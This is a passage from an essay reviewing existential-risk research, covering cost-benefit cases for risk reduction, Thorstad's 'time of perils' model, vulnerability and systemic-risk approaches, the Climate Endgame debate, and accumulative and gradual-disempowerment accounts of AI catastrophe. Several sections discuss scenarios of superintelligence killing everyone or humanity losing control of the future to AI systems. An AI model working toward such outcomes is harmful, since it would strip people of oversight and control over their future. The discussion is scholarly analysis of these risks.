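About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the measures would be worth their cost even if future generations counted for nothing. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions too cautious and think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the department's main value of $11.8 million for a life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be more than twenty times the costs.

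The weakest part of the calculation is the 0.1-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of the possible worlds that fit our present evidence. They call this a low bar, but they don't show how much any particular measure would contribute. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme would stop being worthwhile if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

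AI also accounts for very little of the programme's spending. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, against roughly $300 billion for preventing pandemics. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI spending would be worthwhile if it had about a one-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe during the decade. That low threshold is a good reason to fund AI safety, but it doesn't put AI ahead of biosecurity. The pandemic measures would arguably be worth their cost even if they only prevented disasters like COVID-19, which happen about once a century. AI has no comparable record of disasters to base such an estimate on.

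The programme is harder to justify for donors who can give to any country than for the US government. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance that five billion people die would save five million lives worldwide at $80,000 each, and a cut of 0.5 points would lower the cost to $16,000 each. Alexander's figures imply that health charities can save a life for about $4,300, so a donor who cared only about people now alive would do better to give to those charities than to pay for the whole programme. The $10 billion for AI would match the charities only if it cut the risk by about 0.05 points, half the minimum cut that Shulman and Thornley claim for the entire $400 billion.

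Shulman and Thornley still want longtermists to use cost-benefit analysis when advising governments. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future people never to exist, a government could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, or building sealed underground colonies whose residents would train to restart civilisation. Most voters would reject such policies. They argue that a policy voters could accept would reduce existential risk by almost as much. This partly answers Cremer and Kemp's worry that experts will impose an unusual moral theory on everyone else.

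But people who ignore the far future may also be less cautious about AI. In a comment on Alexander's essay, MacAskill warned that some would decide the danger was worth it because an aligned superintelligence could do so much for them. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years, but would live 80 instead if a superintelligence were built safely. If building it has a probability p of killing her immediately, it gives her an expected 80(1 − p) years. That is more than 40 whenever p is below one half, so she might accept a risk far greater than Ord's 10%.

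She would be unwise to do so if waiting a few years could bring the same benefits with less danger. But the present-day case for taking AI seriously doesn't settle how long people should be willing to wait, and someone who also counts later generations has a reason to wait much longer. MacAskill added that people could solve the alignment problem and still use AI to lock in bad values, which he thought could make the future much less valuable.

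### How small a chance is enough

Loi and colleagues object to treating opinions about AI as if they were measured probabilities. Price (2023), a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that we must often act on opinions anyway. He holds that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it.

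His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100. Neither group had a long enough launch record to calculate the risk, but the warning still deserved attention. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price suggests using commercial aviation's accident rate, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

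A flight and a century of AI development are very different things, but Ord's estimate is a million times higher than that limit. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be far too large. Price also thinks the burden of proof falls on people who want to dismiss the danger, because a mistake on their side would do much more harm. He acknowledges that major figures in the field are on both sides.

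Anyone could abuse this principle by inventing a terrible enough disaster, as in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger claims to be a wizard. Price answers that we should consider the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities they give for AI are far from tiny. Harford reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, personally puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, although other forecasts are much lower. A warning from a researcher who works with these systems is better evidence than the stranger's claim, and it at least justifies an investigation.

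Justifying large sacrifices, or giving AI priority over other dangers, requires a stronger argument. Ord's one-in-30 estimate for pandemics passes Price's test almost as easily as his estimate for AI, and even his one-in-1,000 estimates for nuclear war and climate change are thousands of times above the aviation limit. Price expects other technologies to raise similar questions, so his principle supports taking a long list of risks seriously but doesn't establish which should come first.

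Price also wants the same community to deal with AI's immediate and long-term dangers. He was replying to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to the harms AI already causes. He argues that good regulation has to cover both kinds of danger, and that decisions made now may limit what people can do later. For instance, a regulator with the power to inspect AI companies could look for discriminatory software as well as dangerous capabilities.

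### Why the far future may depend on AI

Longtermists usually assume that humanity will have an enormous future if it survives the present dangers. But if the dangers never end, we shouldn't expect the future to be very long. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what this means for the value of preventing extinction, starting from a simple model he credits to Ord.

In the model, every century of human life has the same value v, and the chance of extinction in every century is r. We get the value of a century only if we survive it. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The total expected value V is therefore

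V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying the series by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting this from V leaves that first term, v(1 − r), so rV = v(1 − r) and V = v(1 − r)/r. The future is therefore worth 4v if r is 0.2 and 999v if r is 0.001.

Suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk, r, but can't affect the risk in later centuries. Our chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If we survive, we get v for this century plus an expected v(1 − r)/r for later centuries, which add up to v/r. The benefit is therefore fr × v/r, or fv. If r = 0.2 and we remove the entire risk (f = 1), the benefit is 0.2 × 5v, or only v.

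The answer would also be v if the risk were 2%. A higher risk gives us more to remove, but it also makes humanity more likely to die out in a later century. In this model, a higher risk therefore doesn't make reducing it more valuable, contrary to what most people would expect.

This affects the comparison between extinction and disasters that humanity would survive. With eight billion people living for 80 years each, a century contains ten billion lives. With a constant 20% risk of extinction each century, the expected future contains 40 billion. Losing those lives would be 40 times as bad as a disaster that kills a billion people. That is still a large difference, but much smaller than the earlier factor of 20,000, which assumed that humanity would last another 200,000 years.

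The result changes if the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 0.2 this century and 0.001 in every later century. Surviving this century then gives us v now and an expected 999v afterwards, or 1,000v in total. Removing all of this century's risk raises our chance of survival by 0.2, so it adds 0.2 × 1,000v = 200v.

If the dangerous period lasts longer, we may survive this century but die in the next. The table below shows the value of removing all of this century's 20% risk, calculated with Thorstad's formula.

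| Number of dangerous centuries, counting this one | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20v | 200v |
| 2 | 16v | 160v |
| 10 | 3.6v | 28v |
| 50 | About v | About v |

Thorstad's other changes to the model raise the value of reducing risk much less when the risk is 20%. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, removing all of this century's risk is worth 5v. If every century has the same value, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth about half of v.

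Longtermists who think existential risk is high today therefore need a reason to expect it to fall soon and sharply. They often point to superintelligence, which, if aligned, might detect new pathogens, prevent wars and manage other dangerous technologies far better than governments can. Thorstad mentions a suggestion he attributes to Bostrom, that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but he sets it aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper.

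If the argument is right, AI is both the largest risk on Ord's list and the best way to escape the others. Getting AI right would matter far more than preventing an equally likely pandemic, because preventing the pandemic would leave the later dangers in place. But Gebru and Torres are right that this makes the fear of AI depend partly on belief in its benefits. A single authority powerful enough to end every other danger could also impose a permanent dystopia.

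The dangerous period might also end in other ways. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped humanity would become wise enough to control its technology, and Ord hopes it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Ord also calls for treaties and institutions to keep the risk low, and thinks they could make substantial progress over several decades. Thorstad doubts that such changes would be large enough. Some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting them with everyone else would make their governments responsible for at most twenty times as many people, whereas the risk in the example above has to fall two-hundredfold.

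The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that wealth could end the danger. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, while engineered pathogens and misaligned AI come from technological progress. The model also describes what would happen if societies spent their resources optimally, but each country would prefer to let the others pay.

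Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid and perhaps from a pandemic, because some settlements would survive. It would help less against a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people into space.

Longtermists don't need to be sure that any of these routes will work. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of lasting a billion years. Suppose we assign a 10% chance to the model in which danger ends after this century and 90% to a constant risk of 20%. Removing this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × v, or about 21v. The far future still adds a good deal to the case for preventing extinction, though how much depends on whether 10% is reasonable.

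Even someone who thinks only superintelligence can end the dangerous period doesn't have to want it soon. On Ord's estimates, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics together carry about a 3.5% existential risk over a century, or roughly 0.4% over a decade if it is spread evenly. If a ten-year delay would reduce the 10% risk from AI by more than 0.4 percentage points, waiting would give humanity a better chance of reaching the safer period.

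## Approaches that start from vulnerability and connected systems

Ord's estimates give each hazard its own probability. Some researchers think such a list leaves out much of what determines how many people die. A large eruption would starve far fewer people in a world with plenty of stored food, and a smaller one could do great damage if governments panicked. These researchers ask which systems people depend on, how those systems break, and how a failure in one spreads to others.

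### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

People who study disasters divide a risk into parts. The hazard is the harmful event, exposure is who or what lies in its path, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. An earthquake in an empty desert is a hazard to which nobody is exposed. In a city, the number of deaths depends heavily on whether the buildings can withstand the shaking. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a reprint of their 2018 paper, write this as a product:

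Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

These quantities have no agreed units, so the formula is mainly a reminder that there is no risk if any factor is zero, and that halving vulnerability helps as much as halving the hazard. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adds response as a fourth part, because what people do about a disaster can make it better or worse.

For example, a volcanic eruption could fill the upper atmosphere with particles and dim the sun. Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could have the same effect. The hazard is the loss of sunlight. Everyone who eats food from the affected farmland is exposed, including people on other continents who import it. They are more vulnerable if they have little stored grain or depend on one or two crops. Governments might respond by sharing food or banning exports.

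Some invented figures show how much the response matters. Suppose the world grows and eats 100 units of grain a year. Exporting countries grow 60 and eat 40, and importing countries grow 40 and eat 60. The eruption then cuts every harvest by 10%.

| What governments do | Grain available to importers | Importers' shortage |
|---|---|---|
| All countries cut consumption by the same proportion | 54 | 10% |
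| Exporters eat as usual and sell what is left | 50 | 17% |
| Exporters ban exports | 36 | 40% |
| Exporters ban exports, but importers have 10 units in store | 46 | 23% |

The hazard is identical in every row, but the worst shortage is four times the mildest. A 40% shortage might also bring down governments, close ports and stop fertiliser deliveries, so that the next harvest would be poor even if the sky had cleared. Real countries could reduce the shortage by eating grain they now feed to animals. But the dimming might last several years, and a small reserve would run out in the first year.

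In a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024), Mani, Tzachor and Cole support Cremer and Kemp's point about smaller eruptions by mapping active volcanoes alongside the factories and transport routes that world trade depends on.

This analysis adds almost nothing for a few hazards. Liu and colleagues give the example of a physics experiment that makes our part of space uninhabitable. No reserve or institution would help against that. A superintelligence determined to kill everyone might be another such hazard, in which case the only sensible policy is to avoid creating it. But the danger from weaker AI systems would depend much more on what people had connected them to.

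### How the field came to study systems

In the anthology's opening chapter, SJ Beard and Torres describe three overlapping waves of research on existential risk. Transhumanists began the field in the early 2000s because they feared that technology might destroy humanity before it delivered utopia. After 2009, effective altruists brought money, new researchers and a longtermist ethic aimed at creating as much value as possible. More recently, people have joined from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and they tend to focus more on how global systems fail and less on ethics.

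Beard and Torres treat the waves as complementary views of one problem. They don't claim that each wave replaced the one before, or that the waves are rival camps. Many researchers have moved between them without feeling that they had changed their minds. This account is milder than the one Torres gives elsewhere.

Beard and Hobson suggest that people are drawn to single, spectacular hazards partly because of the stories they know. In the flood myth, which is more than 4,000 years old, one disaster comes from outside and one man survives because he knows in advance what it will be. A slow decline, or a disaster that many small precautions prevent, makes a worse story. Bostrom had similarly warned of "good-story bias", the tendency to dismiss boring scenarios as far-fetched. His warning is fair, but it doesn't give us a reason to think boring scenarios are more likely.

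The published literature shows a similar change. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched a database of scholarly work for the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" and found 3,437 documents. They grouped documents that cited the same works, then read the most important ones in each group. Early research mostly assessed large hazards separately, while some later work divides risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. A distinct body of research on resilience and food security appeared only in 2015. It grew directly out of the field's founding texts, so the study of vulnerability isn't entirely a reaction against them.

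### Slow routes to collapse

Liu and colleagues accept that an event like a nuclear war could end civilisation, but they deny that it would take anything so dramatic. In a sufficiently fragile society, a minor shock or an accumulation of them might start a collapse. They call such outcomes "boring apocalypses".

They sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them, borrowing three ideas from law.

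| Origin of the vulnerability | Legal parallel | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Being human, here and now | None | We need an almost constant supply of food, water and air |
| Failing to act | Omission | No programme to deflect asteroids; little public investment in food for a volcanic winter |
| Acting carelessly | Negligence | Centralised electricity grids that a solar flare could disable; worldwide dependence on a few staple crops |
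| Acting on purpose | Intention | Missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false; software flaws that spies keep secret for use against rivals |

Sorting vulnerabilities by origin helps because each origin calls for a different remedy. A government can pay for a missing defence, and it can regulate a company that builds a fragile network. A vulnerability that people keep on purpose is harder to remove, since somebody benefits from it. Nuclear states, for example, accept some danger of accidental war because they think a force ready to fire deters attack.

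People also choose exposure for reasons they consider good. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans, although it knew the city would remain unsafe. Residents cared about their homes and history as well as their survival. Liu and colleagues don't blame them, but expect governments to make similar choices about much larger dangers.

Liu and colleagues also worry that a simple technical fix can make the problem worse. Politicians who have funded faster vaccine production or AI safety research may feel they have dealt with the risk of extinction and lose interest in the remaining weaknesses. Defeating a pandemic would achieve little if social strife or ecological collapse destroyed humanity a few decades later. Thorstad similarly argues that surviving one danger is worth less when others remain, but Liu and colleagues reached their view from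 disaster research and law.

Liu and colleagues' evidence for boring apocalypses is weaker than their classification. They cite Jared Diamond's view that civilisations can collapse slowly, but also Niall Ferguson's that a civilisation can seem stable for a long time and then collapse after a small disturbance. Both can be right if weaknesses build up slowly and the end comes quickly. But past collapses were regional and left survivors, so they are weak evidence about whether a worldwide collapse would be permanent. Liu and colleagues reply that formerly separate civilisations have merged into one, which makes a general failure more plausible than it was for the Romans. But the merger also gives a country whose harvest fails more places to buy food.

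### Sorting catastrophes by what breaks

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, offer a more practical scheme. They describe each scenario by answering three questions.

1. Which critical system fails? A critical system is one whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples range from the climate and the human body to food supply and electricity.
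2. How does the failure spread around the world? Dust travels through the air, a virus copies itself and boards aeroplanes, and a computer worm moves through digital networks.
3. Why did nobody prevent or contain it? Individuals may have misjudged the danger, an institution may have had bad incentives, or countries may have failed to cooperate.

Suppose a dangerous virus escapes from a laboratory. It attacks the human body and may then overwhelm hospitals. It spreads because it replicates and because infected people travel. Nobody stopped it because a technician lacked training, the laboratory had too few staff, and no international body checked whether the laboratory was following the rules.

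Now suppose that a similar virus passes from farm animals to people. The same systems fail and the virus spreads by the same routes, so hospitals need much the same preparations. But better laboratory inspections would not have helped, because the failure was too little spending on veterinary surveillance. A list of hazards that says only "pandemic" would not show this difference.

The scheme also groups disasters that would be separate entries on a list. Asteroid strikes, huge volcanic eruptions and nuclear wars have different causes, but all three could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Avin and colleagues therefore suggest planning for them together, for instance by developing foods that don't need photosynthesis. They add that helping against several risks doesn't necessarily make a measure a higher priority, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each hazard also matter.

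A rough calculation shows why they are right to be careful. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%. If a sufficiently large eruption has a 1% chance and an asteroid strike 0.01%, and all three would cause the same famine, a food programme that halved the famine deaths would do as much good as cutting the chance of a famine by about 3 percentage points. The programme would be worth 2.5 points against nuclear war alone, so the other two hazards add only a fifth to its value, because war is much more likely. A treaty that halved the chance of war would also be worth 2.5 points, and it would save the people whom the bombs would have killed.

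Avin and colleagues hope that examining unfamiliar combinations of system, spread and failure will also reveal dangers that nobody has considered. This is a sensible way to search, though they admit it can't rule out surprises. Their scheme still covers AI, since weaponised AI is one of the eight scenarios they classify.

### Climate Endgame

The most prominent attempt to apply this approach to a single problem is *Climate Endgame*. Kemp and colleagues argue that scientists have neglected the worst possible outcomes of climate change, and they propose research on four subjects:

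- how the climate would behave over the long term under extreme warming
- how warming could cause mass illness and death, through famine, extreme weather, war and disease
- how fragile societies are, and how their responses could spread or worsen the damage
- how to combine these findings with other global dangers in an "integrated catastrophe assessment"

"Climate Endgame" separates the science from the ethics, as Cremer and Kemp had proposed a year earlier, and measures catastrophes by deaths and failures of systems such as food supply. It defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population and "decimation" as the loss of a tenth.

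Some of the evidence of neglect comes from computer searches of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. These found that the reports discussed warming of at least 3°C less often than its likelihood would justify. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189, or 9%, discussed extreme health effects or systemic risks such as famine and conflict in any detail. Kemp and colleagues blame the international targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, a scientific culture that avoids sounding alarmist, and the difficulty of studying complex chains of events.

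The neglected outcomes could be severe. In the four regions that grow most of the world's maize, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. If emissions and population growth are fairly high, two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by about 2070, up from 30 million now. Many of these places already have unstable governments.

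Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that such outcomes deserve study but deny that researchers neglect them. About half of the references to scenarios in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts concern two extremely high-emission pathways that many experts now consider implausible. They also object that the scenario behind the figure of two billion people assumes heavy reliance on coal and no climate policy. They think a more plausible high-end path leads to 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. The economic projections they cite put the damage from that warming at roughly 2% to 15% of world output, with income per person still more than doubling in most countries.

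*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that using a high-emissions scenario is not the same as studying a catastrophe. A researcher can run such a scenario through a crop model without asking whether governments would survive the food shortage. I find this persuasive, and the 9% figure supports it, although that count of papers mostly stops in 2013. Kemp and colleagues add that temperatures could exceed the forecasts if the climate reacts more strongly than expected or if emissions continue after 2100. But Burgess and colleagues are right that a striking result based on an unlikely scenario needs a clear label.

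In 2021, the IPCC narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5°C and 4°C, a finding that the review *Extinction of the human species* and Kemp and colleagues both cite. The narrower range makes the worst outcomes less probable but doesn't rule them out, because thawing permafrost and other feedbacks remain uncertain.

In their reply to Burgess and colleagues, Kemp and colleagues also list five layers of risk: emissions, the climate's reaction, the resulting impacts, the fragility of societies and the human response. They calculate that if each layer had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the layers were independent, the chance of avoiding it altogether would be 0.99⁵, or about 95%, leaving a risk of about 5%.

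The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The 99% is only an illustration, and with 99.9% the risk would fall to 0.5%. The calculation also assumes that a bad result in any one layer is enough for a catastrophe, but high emissions kill many people only if the climate also reacts strongly and societies can't cope. If all five layers had to go wrong together, each with an independent chance of 1%, the risk would be one in ten billion. The true risk must lie somewhere between these extremes, since the layers depend on one another and some disasters need fewer failures than others. So the 5% figure shows how small risks can add up, but it is not an estimate of the danger from climate change.

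Burgess and colleagues also warn that fear of catastrophe can produce bad policies. Predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. Sri Lanka's 2021 ban on synthetic fertilisers, motivated by worries about pollution, helped cause an agricultural crisis. Kemp and colleagues reply that false reassurance is dangerous too, and that research on nuclear winter strengthened movements for disarmament. They want citizens to deliberate on the findings before governments act.

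In another reply, *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) fear that talk of catastrophe will make people feel hopeless. They would concentrate on communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people, which are small enough for people to trust each other and large enough to do something useful. In *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) welcome the local work but say there is no strong evidence that discussing extreme risks causes fatalism. Studies of hopeful and fearful messages have mixed results, and worry is among the best predictors of support for climate action.

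Ilan Kelman, a third critic, pointed out that older disciplines already study extremes. One of his examples was Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are normal in certain complex technologies. In *Reply to Kelman* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work draws on these disciplines, but note that few of them consider human extinction.

### How one failure causes another

Systemic risk is the possibility that separate failures will spread until a whole system fails. Kemp and colleagues give a small example: a cyclone destroys a region's power lines, and a heatwave then kills people who can't use fans or air conditioning. Researchers use the newer term "polycrisis" for crises in several global systems that become entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. In the grain example, a food shortage could cause unrest that closes the ports, which would deepen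 the shortage.

A simple model shows why the links matter so much. Suppose that every system that fails causes R others to fail, on average. One initial failure then leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each failure causes R further failures on average, one initial failure leads to a total of two when R = 0.5 and ten when R = 0.9. Cutting R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total to five, whether the first failure came from a flood, a cyberattack or a war. If R is above 1, a single failure may spread through the whole system.

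The model is crude, because real systems differ and nobody has measured R for the world economy. Links between systems can also protect people. Trade usually lets a country with a poor harvest import food, so cutting every link would make ordinary droughts deadlier. Networks are dangerous when everyone depends on the same few suppliers or ports. Kemp and colleagues expect a global failure to begin in one region and then spread, which would leave some time to stop it.

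Some hazards come from within the system they threaten. The economy that warming damages also emits the carbon that causes it, whereas an asteroid would arrive whatever people did. Food shortages caused by warming could also make nuclear war more likely. Separate estimates of the risks from climate change and nuclear war may therefore miss part of the danger or count it twice.

The UN's disaster office has adopted some of this thinking. According to *What could go wrong?*, the office's 2023 report on "hazards with escalation potential" covers hazards that could set off cascades towards global catastrophe when combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures.

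### What to build

People who take this approach spend less effort predicting the next disaster and more limiting the damage from whatever comes. Food is the clearest example. Stored grain gives a country time to respond after a drought, an eruption or a war, and puts its government under less pressure to ban exports. Foods that grow without sunlight would help in a winter lasting several years, when stored food would run out.

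An electricity grid that can run in separate sections is safer from solar flares, storms and cyberattacks, because a fault in one section need not disable the rest. Spare capacity in infrastructure costs money even in years when it isn't needed, so competing companies tend to provide too little of it. Governments may have to require it or pay for it.

Liu and colleagues emphasise laws and institutions most, because many vulnerabilities are social. An agency that people trust can ration food or organise a quarantine, and agreements to keep trade open can help in almost any emergency. Institutions can also create danger. Avin and colleagues point out that before the Fukushima accident, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

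These measures can create new risks. Liu and colleagues mention AI surveillance, which might help the police find someone engineering a pandemic but would also help a dictator find opponents. Surveillance might also make nuclear war more likely by revealing where a rival hides its missiles. Food stockpiles and spare power lines have few such drawbacks, and they would be useful even if no global catastrophe happened.

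### Whether collapse leads to extinction

A longtermist can accept all this and still put AI first. Most of these routes end in famine, war or the fall of governments, which some people would probably survive. Even if 99% of humanity died, 80 million people would be left, many more than were alive during most of our species' history. If extinction is thousands of times worse than a disaster from which humanity recovers, a route that almost never leads to extinction will rank low.

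Researchers who start from vulnerability answer that a collapse could make later extinction more likely. Kemp and colleagues use the term "latent risk" for a danger that is dormant under some conditions and active under others. For example, a rich country can adapt to a hotter climate, but the same heat might stop the survivors of a nuclear war from farming. Climate change could then prevent humanity from recovering from a war it would otherwise have survived.

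How much this adds depends on the chance that connected failures destroy global civilisation and the chance that the survivors never recover. If the first is 10% this century and the second is 1%, the existential risk is 0.1%, the same as Ord's estimate for either climate change or nuclear war. Matching his 10% for AI would take, for example, a 50% chance of collapse and a 20% chance that the survivors never recover. Nobody knows the chance of recovery, as Cremer and Kemp insist, but it would have to be rather low for this risk to match Ord's figure for AI.

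An unstable world might also handle other dangers badly, even if it didn't collapse. If conflict over food and migration stopped countries from cooperating on AI, and this raised the risk from AI from 10% to 11%, the extra percentage point would be ten times Ord's estimate of the risk from climate change. Liu and colleagues take this possibility seriously. But anyone who counts such indirect effects also has to count those that could lower the risk, since a world too poor to keep its chip factories running couldn't build a superintelligence.

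The approach also gives no simple ranking of dangers. Liu and colleagues concede that the added complexity makes it harder to decide what to do. If every system affects every other, supporters of almost any project can claim that it would prevent a catastrophe. Beard and Hobson say that people often ask existential risk researchers what we should worry about most, and they think the question comes from the story of Noah. A donor with $10 million still has to choose. She could compare projects instead of hazards, asking how many deaths each dollar would prevent across all the disasters in which a grain store or a stronger grid would help. But she would still need to estimate how likely those disasters are, and how much of her money would be better spent on preventing the few that no grain store could survive.

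## Broader priorities within AI safety and within longtermism

A donor who has decided to work on AI still has to choose among AI problems, and a longtermist still has to choose among ways of improving the far future. Several researchers who prioritize AI or the far future think that people make these choices too narrowly. They want to do more than stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

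### How smaller harms could add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In a "decisive" catastrophe, one extremely capable system abruptly kills everyone or ends humanity's prospects, as in Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many lesser harms from AI weaken society until it cannot survive a shock it would once have withstood. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

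Her main example is an imagined world in 2040, where AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Five kinds of harm have been growing there, and she calls the combination "the perfect storm MISTER".

- **Manipulation:** personalised propaganda and faked videos make rational public debate nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity:** criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories design deadlier pathogens with AI, and people can't tell whether a message really came from a friend.
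- **Surveillance and the erosion of trust:** democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens, who begin to censor themselves.
- **Economic destabilisation:** automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.
- **Rights infringement:** AI systems invade people's privacy and single some of them out unfairly.

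Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, leaving billions of people without electricity. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided the public, so governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail as conditions change. With every government busy at home, nobody organises a global response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

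An example with invented numbers shows why studying these harms separately could be a mistake. Suppose society has a one-in-10,000 chance of collapsing each year, and each of the five harms multiplies this chance by 1.6. Over 50 years, the chance of collapse is about 0.5% with none of the harms, 0.8% with one and 5% with all five. A regulator who looked at only one harm would see a small increase and might reasonably ignore it. If the harms didn't multiply one another's effects, and each added 0.3 percentage points instead, the chance with all five would be only 2%. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

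Kasirzadeh wants a network of regulators from different sectors to share data about AI's effects, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. The network might study how job losses and fake news together affect trust in elections. A funder interested only in extinction by superintelligence would have little reason to fund such work. Kasirzadeh would still put the most advanced AI development under central, international oversight, because a decisive catastrophe could happen too fast for the network to stop it.

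The weak point in Kasirzadeh's argument is her claim that the collapse would be permanent. Like Liu and colleagues, she relies on the modern world being far more connected than earlier civilisations, and she cites COVID-19 as an example. COVID-19 is evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but the world recovered from it. She also argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the trigger in her scenario is an attack that blacks out parts of three continents, which would be a disaster even in a healthy one.

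### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that doesn't require a collapse. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but even more because these institutions can't run without human work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey orders.

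Now suppose AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply. Companies that let AI make decisions outcompete those that insist on human oversight. Wages fall, so businesses have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Governments collect taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to educate or listen to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue. Automated police and soldiers can't refuse orders out of conscience, which makes an uprising less likely to succeed. Companies then use their growing wealth to lobby for more automation. All of this could happen even if no AI sought power and every system did what its owner asked.

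For example, suppose half of an economy belongs to companies whose managers check every important decision, and these companies grow by 3% a year. The other half belongs to companies that leave decisions to AI and grow by 6%. After 50 years, the second group would have about 81% of the economy, although the first would have more than quadrupled in size. The cautious companies would have much less influence, even though nobody had taken anything from them.

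Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome "relative disempowerment", in which people may be richer than before but decide less and less of what happens. In "absolute disempowerment", AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford food, which could kill everyone. Relative disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if losing control of the future counts as losing humanity's potential, which is the part of the definition that critics dispute. Someone who cares only that people live well might accept relative disempowerment if the good living conditions lasted. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would be safe, because people would have little power left to protect themselves.

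Kulveit and colleagues object to the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, because citizens would then depend entirely on a state that no longer depended on them. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process. Among other things, they propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. A funder concerned only with a sudden takeover wouldn't need these statistics. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a simplified version of the scenario, in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford to live. According to the paper, much of the work of managing this risk comes after AI is released, and involves controlling how society adopts it and making sure that people's needs are met.

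Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that reduces it. People who expect AI to take their jobs may organise, strike or elect governments that restrict it, and may do so before AI can replace them. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

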